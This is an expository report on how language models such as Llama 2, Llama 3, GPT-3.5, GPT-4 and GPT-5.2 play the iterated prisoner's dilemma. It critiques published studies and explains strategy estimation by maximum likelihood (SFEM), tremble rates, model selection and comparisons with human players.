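| GPT-3.5 | 20% to 40% for α below 0.5, then higher, but never complete | Nice, though least so; a milder version of the same shift | GRIM, then ALLC above about 0.6 |
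| Llama 3 | Below 30% for every α under 1, then nearly 100% | Nice; troublemaking and rarely forgiving unless α = 1 | GRIM throughout |

The fitted strategies come from SFEM, which uses maximum likelihood to estimate how well each strategy on a list explains the moves. None of the other strategies on the list, including TFT and WSLS, fitted any model well.

*Nicer Than Humans* describes Llama 3 as exploitative, but its cooperation curve looks much more like GRIM's. A GRIM player cooperates up to and including the round of the opponent's first defection. On average that is two rounds out of 100 when α is 0.5 and ten when α is 0.9, but all 100 when α is 1. This rule produces a low curve that jumps suddenly as α reaches 1. An exploitative player would instead defect against ALLC, where defection earns the most points. Llama 3 cooperated there and earned about 300 points a game when 500 were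 available. GRIM also explains how Llama 3 could be both nice and troublemaking, since the troublemaking score counts every move of a continuing grudge.

GPT-3.5 scored above 0.5 for niceness even against ALLC. Since ALLC never defects, a score of 0.5 means that the model played half of its 100-round games without defecting once. If its defections were independent, a 0.7% chance of defecting in each round would be enough to produce that score. This is a demanding test, so GPT-3.5's low rank among the three models shouldn't count heavily against it.

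No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at any single value of α, whereas Axelrod found that the most successful strategies were all three. Unlike TFT, which both retaliates and forgives, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 retaliated against hostile opponents without forgiving them, and forgave friendlier ones without retaliating much. But if the researchers counted only immediate cooperation as forgiveness, part of this finding would follow from the formulas.

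Temperature had little effect on the broad pattern. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played again at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and their cooperation curves correlated at 0.97 or higher, although GPT-3.5's rose more steeply at low temperature. The researchers couldn't retest Llama 2 because Hugging Face had withdrawn it from the service they used.

### "Nicer than humans"

*Nicer Than Humans* got its title in its first version, which tested only Llama 2. The 2025 conference version covers three models, and Fontana, Pierri and Aiello apply the title's comparison to only two of them, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They call Llama 3 more similar to people.

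The human figures come from earlier experiments, mainly by Dal Bó and Fréchette and by Romero and Rosokha, because the study had no human participants. In those experiments, people played each other in games with an uncertain end and various payoffs. When the game was likely to stop soon and the temptation to defect was large, 70% to 90% of the strategies people used were closest to ALLD. When games were longer and the reward for cooperation was better, people used strategies like TFT and GRIM more often.

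*Nicer Than Humans* matches these two situations with hostile and friendly random opponents, but they are different kinds of situation. A person in a short game with poor rewards has little to gain from cooperating, even with a willing partner. A model facing a hostile random opponent has a long game, ordinary payoffs and a partner who keeps defecting. The experiments don't show how people would play against that partner, and people might well stop cooperating just as quickly.

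The comparison in hostile conditions also rests on a very small difference. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 count as more cooperative than people there because GRIM fits them best, while ALLD best fits people. But against an opponent who cooperates 20% of the time, GRIM cooperates in only 1.25 rounds out of 100 on average. The supposed difference in character is therefore roughly the opening move, which leaves little data for a likelihood fit to distinguish GRIM from ALLD.

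With friendlier opponents, the gap between models and people is larger and harder to dismiss. ALLC fits Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best, whereas people mix TFT and GRIM. But a random opponent can't respond to forgiveness or retaliation. Between people, forgiveness may bring back cooperation, and retaliation may teach the other player to stop defecting. Against an opponent at α = 0.7, a player who always cooperates earns about 210 points in 100 rounds, compared with 380 for always defecting. Llama 2's behaviour there could be kindness, but it could equally be a failure to notice that cooperating has no effect on the opponent.

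A fair test of the title's claim would have people and models play the same opponents under the same conditions. The study does show that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated defections in up to about 30% of the opponent's moves without turning to lasting retaliation.

### Squaring this with GPT-4

The apparent conflict between this result and GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection mostly disappears when the same formulas are applied to GPT-4's game in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. GPT-4 cooperated once and defected nine times, which makes it nice (1) and fully retaliatory (1/1). It gets eight penalties for ignoring the opponent's renewed cooperation, so its forgiving score is 0/(1 + 8), or 0, and its troublemaking score is 8/8, or 1.

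Llama 3 also fits this profile, as it was nice and troublemaking but rarely forgiving. A model can therefore be nice and never forgive. The two studies also tested different sets of models. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello didn't include GPT-4, and Llama 2, the one model in both studies, was lenient in both.

In one study, Llama 2 never defected in ten rounds against ALLD when the moves were labelled with neutral letters, but in the other it switched to defecting within about ten rounds when they were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". The prompts differed in several other ways too, so the names may not be the cause. Either way, Llama 2's retaliatory score depends partly on the set-up.

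These models are all old now, so their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That range is too wide for a general claim that language models are nicer or nastier than people to mean much. Affonso also defines forgiveness more simply, as the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects, with no penalties, so the forgiveness scores aren't interchangeable with those from 2024.

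Nanni did reuse the older formulas, and the niceness scores are very low, at 0.19 to 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.26 to 0.28 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. These averages are hard to interpret because they pool three sets of payoffs, only one of which is a prisoner's dilemma. In another, "Defect" is the best move for the pair. The averages also include games in which the adviser was ordered to recommend a particular move. GPT-4o-mini cooperated about 70% of the time when the adviser had to recommend defecting and 5% to 14% of the time when the adviser had to recommend cooperating, so an average across these games doesn't describe how the model plays under either order.

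### A tournament with 240 classical strategies

Random opponents test only part of what a strategy can do. Singh and colleagues had language models play one another and the 240 strategies collected from Axelrod's tournaments and later work. Games lasted 50 rounds or an uncertain number of rounds, with 20 repetitions of each pairing. Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies and were nice, provocable and generous.

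The evidence for the traits is thin. The study measures niceness by cooperation in the first round, so a player who cooperated once and then defected 49 times would count as nice. Provocability appears to correspond to the study's retaliation score, the tendency to defect straight after the opponent does. The study gives no formula for generosity. The table of trait scores lists thirteen classical strategies and no language models, and some of the scores are puzzling. ALLC scores 0 for forgiveness although it forgives every defection, perhaps because it met none in those games. Suspicious TFT scores 100 for forgiveness and 0 for retaliation, but it copies every defection, so it should score the opposite.

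The performance results also fit poorly with the description of the models as generous. Singh and colleagues track how many games the models won and by how much they outscored their opponents. A player who defects while the opponent cooperates scores 5 to the opponent's 0, and a player can finish a game ahead only by doing this more often than the opponent does. TFT can never finish a game ahead, yet it won Axelrod's tournaments on total points. A growing lead in wins is therefore a sign of exploitation or long grudges.

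### Switching strategy in mid-game

In another experiment, the opponent changed strategy partway through the game. Singh and colleagues write in the abstract that models responded within a few rounds, "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability", but in the introduction they write that models adapted more slowly and less well than people. The table below shows their data, with a last column added to give the highest average payoff possible at each cooperation rate. Cooperating earns at most 3 and defecting at most 5, so a player who cooperates in a fraction c of rounds can average at most 5 − 2c.

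| Player and opponent | Rounds to recover | Cooperation | Reported payoff | Highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed strategy | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
| Model, fixed strategy | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| People, one switch | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Model, one switch | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| People, AI opponent | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 69.1% | 3.95 | 3.62 |

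The figures support the abstract. After a switch, the model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The introduction also mentions a difference of 24.5 rounds, which matches nothing in the table. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that people kept up more cooperation after the switch also conflicts with the table, where people cooperated 62.3% of the time and the model 66.8%. People did cooperate more than 66.8% of the time against a fixed strategy and against an AI opponent, but those are different conditions.

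The faster recovery is weak evidence, though. The comparison involves ten people and one unnamed model, the best performer in the tournament. The study doesn't specify whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard errors, a difference of 1.7 rounds could easily be chance. The payoffs are also too high for the stated cooperation rates. Averaging 4.25 would require defecting on a cooperator in at least 62.5% of rounds, but the model reportedly defected in fewer than 19%. Even if the payoff and cooperation columns cover different parts of the game, that can't explain the mismatch in games against a fixed strategy, which had no switch to divide them. It is also unclear what the players in those games were recovering from.

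A quick recovery of cooperation is not always a good response. When the opponent changed from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly climbed back. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a model learning that defection has become the best move. But a model that had learned this would keep defecting, and returning to cooperation with a constant defector looks more like Llama 2's drift. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to count the rounds until the player reaches the best reply to the new strategy. That reply is defection after a switch to ALLD, but renewed cooperation after a switch to TFT if the game is long enough.

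## Estimating strategies by maximum likelihood

Trait scores describe a player's moves but don't identify the rule behind them. The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) starts from a list of possible rules. For each rule, the researcher works out what a player following it would have done at every point in the game, and counts each move where the real player did something else as a mistake. The fewer mistakes there are under a rule, the more likely that rule is.

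Economists developed the method for experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, applied it to students in New York, and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, extended it to games in which a player's move was sometimes switched by chance. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that there are infinitely many possible strategies but only a finite number of observed moves, so the data alone can't identify a player's strategy. Every SFEM result therefore depends on which strategies the researchers choose to compare. Dal Bó and Fréchette chose six: ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2, which answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again.

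### The likelihood of a game

The researcher first writes down the move that each strategy prescribes in every round, given the actual moves in earlier rounds. In round five, for example, TFT prescribes the opponent's move from round four, even if the player departed from TFT in rounds two and three. The researcher then counts the rounds in which the player made the prescribed move.

If players never made mistakes, a single mismatch would rule a strategy out. SFEM allows for trembles, which are departures from the strategy by error, and gives them the same probability γ in every round. If m of a player's n moves match strategy k, the probability of those moves under k is

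P(k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m)

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 cooperates once and then defects nine times against an opponent that defects only in round one. The table gives the likelihood of these moves for γ = 0.1.

| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | C D D D D D D D D D | 10 | 0.9^10 = 0.35 |
| WSLS | C D D D D D D D D D | 10 | 0.9^10 = 0.35 |
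| Cooperate once, then always defect | C D D D D D D D D D | 10 | 0.9^10 = 0.35 |
| ALLD | D D D D D D D D D D | 9 | 0.9^9 × 0.1 = 0.039 |
| TFT | C D C C C C C C C C | 2 | 0.9^2 × 0.1^8 = 0.0000000081 |
| ALLC | C C C C C C C C C C | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1^9 = 0.0000000009 |

GRIM is nine times as likely as ALLD, entirely because of the opening move. The ratio is (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the assumed tremble rate, so it is 49 to 1 if players tremble in 2% of rounds but only 4 to 1 if they tremble in 20%. If we instead give each strategy the tremble rate that maximizes its likelihood (0 for GRIM and 0.1 for ALLD), GRIM is about 26 times as likely.

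The likelihood of GRIM is 9^8, or about 43 million, times that of TFT, but this ratio overstates the evidence for GRIM. The formula treats TFT's eight mismatches as independent errors, although GPT-4's defections were not independent of each other.

Two other strategies fit this game as well as GRIM does. GPT-4's games against ALLD and ALLC break the tie. If GPT-4 followed the same strategy in all three games, the likelihoods multiply, so the researcher can simply add up the mismatches. (The table assumes that the one time GPT-4 cooperated with ALLD was in round one.)

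| Strategy | Opponent defects once | ALLD | ALLC | Mismatches in 30 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| WSLS | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cooperate once, then always defect | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| ALLC | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Each rival to GRIM fails to fit at least one game. GPT-4's game with Claude 2 would add at least one mismatch for GRIM, but GRIM could still fit best because SFEM allows for trembles.

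### From likelihoods to shares

With data from many players, SFEM estimates the share of them who follow each strategy. Let πₖ be the share for strategy k and Pᵢ(k) the likelihood of player i's moves under that strategy. The estimates are the shares and the tremble probability γ that maximise

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k) )

The inner sum is the probability of one player's moves when the researcher doesn't know which strategy the player follows. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all players. The shares can't be negative and must sum to one, so a list of six strategies has six free parameters, which are five of the shares and γ.

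The estimated shares also affect how the researcher classifies each player. The probability that player i follows strategy k is πₖPᵢ(k) divided by the inner sum. If GRIM and ALLD are equally common, the player in the first example is nine times as likely to be following GRIM as ALLD. But if 90% of players follow ALLD and 10% follow GRIM, the odds are even, because ALLD's greater frequency cancels the evidence from the opening move.

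When two strategies fit every player's choices equally well, the likelihood depends only on their combined share. If GRIM and WSLS together account for 60% of players, splits of 60 and 0, 30 and 30, or 0 and 60 all give the same likelihood. The software may still report one of these splits, and which one it reports can depend on where its search began.

#### Two meanings of gamma

Papers use γ in two ways. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, use it for the probability of a tremble, as this report does. The two original papers use it for a noise scale, which Fudenberg and colleagues convert to a tremble probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(1/γ)). A noise scale of about 0.455 therefore corresponds to a tremble probability of 10%. In one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments γ is 0.362, which means that about 6% of moves are errors, not 36%. Dvorak (2023), in *stratEst*,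 got the same 6% when he repeated the estimate with his free software package.

#### Exact definitions

Trembles can also make two otherwise equivalent descriptions of a strategy differ. Without errors, GRIM can be played using only the last round. But if a GRIM player is punishing an opponent who has returned to cooperation, and the GRIM player cooperates by mistake, the last outcome is CC. The memory-one version of GRIM then goes back to cooperating, while the version that defects forever does not.

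T2 is a worse case because published descriptions of it differ. Dal Bó and Fréchette have the opponent's defection trigger the punishment, while Fudenberg and colleagues have either player's defection trigger it. In GPT-4's game against the opponent that defects once, the first version fails to match seven of GPT-4's moves and the second fails to match three. With γ at 0.1, the second version's likelihood is 6,561 times as high. Dvorak's package avoids this ambiguity by storing each strategy as a set of states, with a move for each state and a rule for changing state after each outcome. Publishing these definitions would let other researchers check what "GRIM" or "T2" meant.

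### How precise the shares are

To measure uncertainty, Fudenberg and colleagues randomly drew 100 new samples of participants from their original sample, with replacement and each of the same size as the original, and estimated the shares in each. The standard error of a share is its standard deviation across the 100 samples. This bootstrap resamples whole participants because one person's moves depend on each other. Dvorak recommends the same approach because the package's faster default can understate standard errors for shares close to 0 or 1.

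The standard errors can be large. For one treatment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that 27% of participants followed GRIM, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, so the data were compatible with hardly anyone following it. For another, they estimated that 92% followed ALLD, with a standard error of 8.5 points. Dvorak's bootstrap of the same data gives a standard error of 4.3 points, presumably because it resamples differently.

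A share of zero with a standard error of zero, which appears several times in these tables, doesn't prove that nobody uses the strategy. If a strategy isn't needed to explain the moves of any participant in the sample, it won't be needed in any resample of those participants either. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded from simulations that, with their data, they could detect strategies used by at least 5% of players but might miss rarer ones.

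Those simulations used 60 computer players with known strategies, who played four games each. The estimated shares were within four percentage points of the true ones. This was an easier test than real data, however, because the simulated players used only strategies on the list and made almost no errors in choosing their moves. The human participants departed from their best-fitting strategies in about 9% to 12% of choices.

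Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a more realistic check. They had people specify their strategies, then tried to recover those strategies statistically from the moves alone, which worked fairly well. Most participants chose ALLD, TFT or GRIM, so this is good evidence that the method works for simple human strategies. It is weaker evidence for language models, which might follow rules that people rarely use.

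### Choosing the list

A longer list of strategies never lowers the maximum likelihood, since the extra shares can be zero. Researchers therefore often choose between lists with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of free parameters, N the number of observations and L the maximum likelihood. Researchers choose the model with the lowest BIC. Each additional strategy adds one free share, so it lowers the BIC only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √N. Three of Anwar and Georgalos's four treatments have 54 people and 1,620 moves each. At that size, the likelihood has to rise about sevenfold if N counts people and fortyfold if it counts moves, so a paper should state which it used.

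Anwar and Georgalos studied people playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and against each other. Earlier work with the same game used 24 candidate strategies, but Anwar and Georgalos cut the list to Dal Bó and Fréchette's original six because their games were short and a long list might fit noise. They also tried lists that included suspicious TFT and random play, and reported the list with the best BIC.

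Bland (2020) compared 60 versions of the model in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*. The version he selected also has six strategies, but its tremble rate varies with the strategy. This is plausible, since always defecting is easier to do without mistakes than keeping track of an opponent's last two moves. A single tremble rate would be too high for players who always defect and too low for those who track moves. But when Fudenberg and colleagues checked this in their own data, separate tremble rates hardly changed the shares.

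BIC ranks only the lists of strategies that a researcher tries, and all of them may be poor. Also, if GRIM and WSLS prescribe the same moves throughout, dropping either one leaves the likelihood unchanged and improves the BIC, so BIC can't determine which one to keep. A reader who sees only GRIM in the final table may then think that the data ruled out WSLS.

### When strategies can't be told apart

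If neither player ever defects, ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS, T2 and tit-for-two-tats all prescribe cooperation in every round. After 100 rounds, each has the same likelihood, (1 − γ)^100. Playing for longer doesn't help tell them apart, because they differ only after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos warn about this problem in their results, because fewer than one round in six followed a defection when people could chat with GPT-5.2.

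*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes experiments in which people looked at records of play and built a rule to fit them. When several rules fitted equally well, people tended to choose one that punishes defection. A researcher who interprets GPT-4's nine defections as a grudge could likewise be choosing a punishing rule when others fit equally well.

Specialists have also inferred too much from part of a record. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, Wedekind and Milinski took people's rare cooperation after DC in a 1996 experiment as evidence of WSLS, although GRIM also defects after DC. The two strategies differ after DD, where only WSLS cooperates. The participants rarely cooperated after DD, so Fudenberg and colleagues think the data look more like some form of GRIM.

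#### Random opponents

An opponent that cooperates at random with probability α separates some strategies much better than others. For example, GRIM and ALLD behave differently only until the opponent first defects, which takes about 1/(1 − α) rounds on average, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000.

GRIM is even harder to distinguish from cooperating once and then always defecting. The two strategies differ in α/(1 − α) rounds per game on average, which is a quarter of a round when α is 0.2. In 80% of such games the opponent defects in round one, and both strategies then prescribe the same moves. A model that cooperates only in round one could easily be mistaken for one that plays GRIM, especially if the list of candidate strategies doesn't include cooperating once and then always defecting.

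TFT and GRIM are easy to tell apart against the same opponent. After the first defection, TFT cooperates whenever the opponent has just cooperated, while GRIM always defects, so their moves differ in a fraction α of the remaining rounds. For each pair of strategies, the number of rounds in which they choose different moves is therefore a better measure of how much a game reveals than its length.

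#### Adding mistakes

Another way to make strategies diverge is to wait for mistakes. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (2021)* considers an observer who watches two players using the same memory-one strategy and tries to work out the best reply to it. The observer needs far more than 1/ε observations, where ε is the error rate, so if 1% of moves are errors, the observer needs far more than 100 rounds.

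Fudenberg and colleagues sped this up by adding mistakes on purpose. In their main treatments, the computer switched each chosen move to the opposite with probability 1/8, and participants knew this. The researchers recorded both the intended and actual moves, so they could separate the imposed errors from people's choices. The same design would work with a language model.

However, adding errors changes how people play. Without errors, people who had been cooperating continued to cooperate after 42% of their partner's first defections. At the same payoffs, this rose to 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and to 66% with a rate of 1/8. GPT-4 also became more forgiving when its prompt mentioned mistakes. Announced errors make a player's strategy easier to identify, but the player might use a different strategy without them.

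### A scripted opponent that separates the strategies

A researcher can instead fix the opponent's moves in advance so that the candidate strategies respond differently, and ten moves are enough to separate six common strategies. The researcher loses nothing by provoking the player, whereas Li's tournament program had to give up the most revealing probe to keep cooperation with GRIM possible.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
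|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted opponent | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |

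The defection in round two shows whether the player retaliates, and the three cooperative moves after it give the player time to forgive. The double defection in rounds six and seven makes a tit-for-two-tats player retaliate. It also separates WSLS from GRIM, because a WSLS player who has been exploiting the opponent then earns only 1 and switches to cooperation.

All six rows are different, but some differ by just one move. ALLC and tit-for-two-tats disagree only in round eight. With γ at 0.1, one game gives a likelihood ratio of nine to one in favour of the right strategy, and an ALLC player who trembles in round eight looks exactly like a tit-for-two-tats player. Adding two more pairs of consecutive defections, separated by cooperation, would raise the ratio to 9^3, or 729 to one.

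GRIM and WSLS also differ by one move in the table, but the evidence is stronger if the player follows GRIM. The table lists the moves of players who follow each strategy perfectly, whereas a likelihood uses the history that the player actually created. After a GRIM player defects in round seven, the last outcome is DD for a second time, so WSLS prescribes cooperation in round eight as well. WSLS then has two mismatches, and the likelihood ratio favors GRIM by 81 to one. If the player follows WSLS, GRIM has only the mismatch in round seven, and the ratio favors WSLS by nine to one. Before running the experiment on a model, a researcher should therefore simulate each strategy, with trembles, and check how often the fit recovers it.

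The script would need changes for a different list of strategies. With this script, for example, Forgiver differs from TFT only in round eight, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects differs from GRIM only in round two. Distinguishing a grudge from exploitation also requires an opponent that can punish, which a script can't do.

### When the true strategy is missing

SFEM always divides the players among the strategies on the list, even if no player uses any of them, so the choice of list can greatly affect the results. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had played, many said that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. Of the six original strategies, only ALLC does this, so the researchers extended the list to 20. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, strategies that tolerate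 a first defection made up 60% to 63% of the total, and WSLS made up none of it.

They also applied a longer list of strategies to Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. The table gives both sets of estimates for the treatment with a continuation probability of 3/4 and a reward of 40 for mutual cooperation.

| Strategy | Original six strategies | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 11% | 11% |
| ALLC | 30% | 0% |
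| TFT | 33% | 21% |
| GRIM | 27% | 4% |
| Punish each defection twice | not listed | 35% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | not listed | 22% |
| Suspicious TFT | not listed | 8% |

The two estimates use slightly different selections of late games, which may explain some of the changes. Even so, ALLD's share stayed the same, while ALLC disappeared and most of GRIM's share went to strategies that had been missing. The split between constant defectors and everyone else seems much more reliable than the split among cooperative strategies, but whether players count as forgiving depends on how the cooperative strategies are divided.

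Strategies that act at random cause a similar problem. In simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, SFEM classified players of generous TFT as playing tit-for-three-tats, which defects only after three defections in a row. Both strategies often cooperate after a defection, but generous TFT does so at random, while tit-for-three-tats follows a fixed rule. Language models sample their answers at random at most temperature settings, so SFEM could easily misclassify them in the same way if its list of strategies contained only fixed rules. Fudenberg and colleagues found that they could distinguish generous TFT from tit-for-three-tats by adding random strategies to the list.

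Some researchers do not start from a list of candidate strategies. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies reached very different conclusions partly because they assumed different strategies. They had 188 people play for 100 rounds, with either one partner throughout or a new one each round. An algorithm grouped players by how often they had experienced CC, CD, DC and DD, and then by how they responded to each. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup, which describes play as a few unseen states, each with its own probability of cooperating. Among people with a fixed partner, they found behaviour resembling ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS.

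This approach can reveal a strategy that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing histories. Two TFT players would end up in different groups if one met a cooperator and the other met a defector. The approach also needs a lot of data. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game.

### Trembles that follow a pattern

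The tremble rate includes every move that the listed strategies don't explain, not just accidents. In Pal and colleagues' games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last one. ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS all match its other nine moves. SFEM would estimate a cooperative strategy with a 10% tremble rate, as if GPT-5 slipped at random once a game.

A simple way to check whether mismatches are accidents is to list them by round and by the outcome of the previous round. Real accidents should be scattered. Mismatches that cluster in the last round suggest that the player is looking ahead to the end, and mismatches that cluster after DD suggest that the estimated strategy is wrong. The tremble rate should also fit what is known about the player. A model at temperature 0 makes few random choices, so a high tremble rate probably means that the list of candidate strategies is incomplete.

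### Many runs of one model

In experiments with people, each participant is a different player, so the shares describe a population. Running one model 100 times produces 100 games from the same model, so a result of 70% TFT and 30% ALLC would not mean that the model contains two kinds of player.

Suppose the model always uses generous TFT and cooperates right after a defection with probability 0.3. Against an opponent that defects only once, it would cooperate throughout in about 30 of 100 runs, and retaliate once before resuming cooperation in the other 70. SFEM with a list of fixed rules would estimate 30% ALLC and 70% TFT, although the model followed the same rule in every run. If each run included several provocations, the model would forgive some and punish others, and the mistake would be easier to spot.

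Standard errors can mislead here too. If 100 runs at temperature 0 produce identical games, every bootstrap sample is identical and the standard error is zero. That precision applies only to the prompt used. To find out whether the model follows the same strategy under other prompts, a researcher would have to vary the prompt and resample whole prompts rather than runs. The estimate can also depend on the opponents. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences in GPT-5.2's estimated strategy between treatments to the histories of play it encountered, not to any change in the model.

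*Nicer Than Humans* gives each of eight strategies a fit score between 0 and 1 for each game, then averages the scores over games. Unlike the shares in the formula above, these scores need not add up to one. Two strategies that prescribe the same moves could both score close to 1, but they would have to divide a share between them. An average score of 0.6 for GRIM therefore means the model's games resembled GRIM to some degree, not that it played GRIM in 60% of them.

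## Comparing models with human players

A claim that a model is nicer or less forgiving than people needs a human baseline, and people don't all play the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same way. Most choose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) found that the mix varied systematically with the payoffs and the continuation probability. Their earlier working paper, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, reports that win-stay, lose-shift was not prevalent, and that asking people to design a strategy to play in their place had a negligible effect on their behaviour.

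### How people play

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier laboratory data with results from 240 new participants. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while the reward for mutual cooperation and the continuation probability varied. The table gives the percentage of moves in which people cooperated.

| Continuation probability | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
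|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 57% | 83% | 88% |

Two GRIM players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 0.72 with a reward of 32, 0.40 with a reward of 40 and 0.08 with a reward of 48. But meeting this threshold isn't enough to make people cooperate. With a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 0.75, they cooperated only 19% of the time.

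The likely reason is that cooperating was risky. In that game, cooperating with a GRIM player is worth 32/0.25, or 128, while defecting from the start is worth 50 + 75, or 125. Against a player who always defects (ALLD), opening with cooperation earns 13 less than defecting, because the player gets 12 instead of 25. Someone choosing between GRIM and ALLD should choose GRIM only if they think the other player is at least 13/(13 + 3), or 81%, likely to be playing GRIM too. With a reward of 40, the required probability falls to 27%, and people cooperated 60% of the time.

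People's strategies change along with their cooperation rates. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 estimates, ALLD's share was 92% in one treatment but 11% in the treatment with a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 0.75. In Kasberger and colleagues' own four treatments, which had the higher rewards and continuation probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, ALLD's share was 5% or less. People cooperated most of the time in these treatments, but ALLC, which cooperates unconditionally, accounted for no more than 8% of play. TFT, GRIM and their variants accounted for 83% to 95%.

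Noise affects how people respond to a defection. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish lenient strategies, which don't retaliate after a first defection, from forgiving ones, which retaliate but then try to return to cooperation. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. In games where chance sometimes switched players' moves and cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving.

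People may not follow fixed rules at all. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2024) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. The two cooperating types differ in how often they cooperate in round one, but both follow "semi-grim" strategies, choosing partly at random and being equally likely to cooperate after CD and after DC. If this is right, an estimate that 40% of people play TFT is only an approximation, because TFT responds to CD and DC in opposite ways. It is therefore worth comparing people and models on observed behaviour as well as on estimated strategies.

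### People playing GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos made both comparisons in an experiment with 234 participants at two British universities in 2026. Each participant played seven games with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. In three treatments, participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, with no chat, chat only before the first round of each game, or chat before every round. In a fourth treatment, people played each other and could chat before every round.

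The researchers reset GPT-5.2 before each game, so it had no record of a participant's earlier games, whereas participants remembered those games and could learn from them. The two moves had the neutral names A and B. The researchers based each participant's pay on one randomly chosen game.

Cooperation was easier to sustain here than in many earlier experiments. GRIM can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least 0.35, and choosing GRIM over ALLD makes sense if the partner is at least 27% likely to do the same. Participants still cooperated only 49% of the time with GPT-5.2 when they couldn't chat. One conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. With a human partner and chat before every round, participants cooperated 76% of the time.

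Anwar and Georgalos used SFEM to estimate strategy shares for both sides.

| | ALLD | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | T2 | Tremble rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no chat | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 16.5% |
| People, chat before the game | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 12% | 8% | 9.0% |
| People, chat every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 21% | 21% | 10.0% |
| People with a human partner, chat every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 8% | 5% | 9.2% |
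| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0% | 0% | 90% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the game | 0% | 5% | 47% | 43% | 0% | 5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 0% | 23% | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 3.4% |

GPT-5.2 followed the listed strategies more closely than human players did, with tremble rates of about 3%, compared with 9% or more for people. Its estimated share of ALLD was zero in every treatment.

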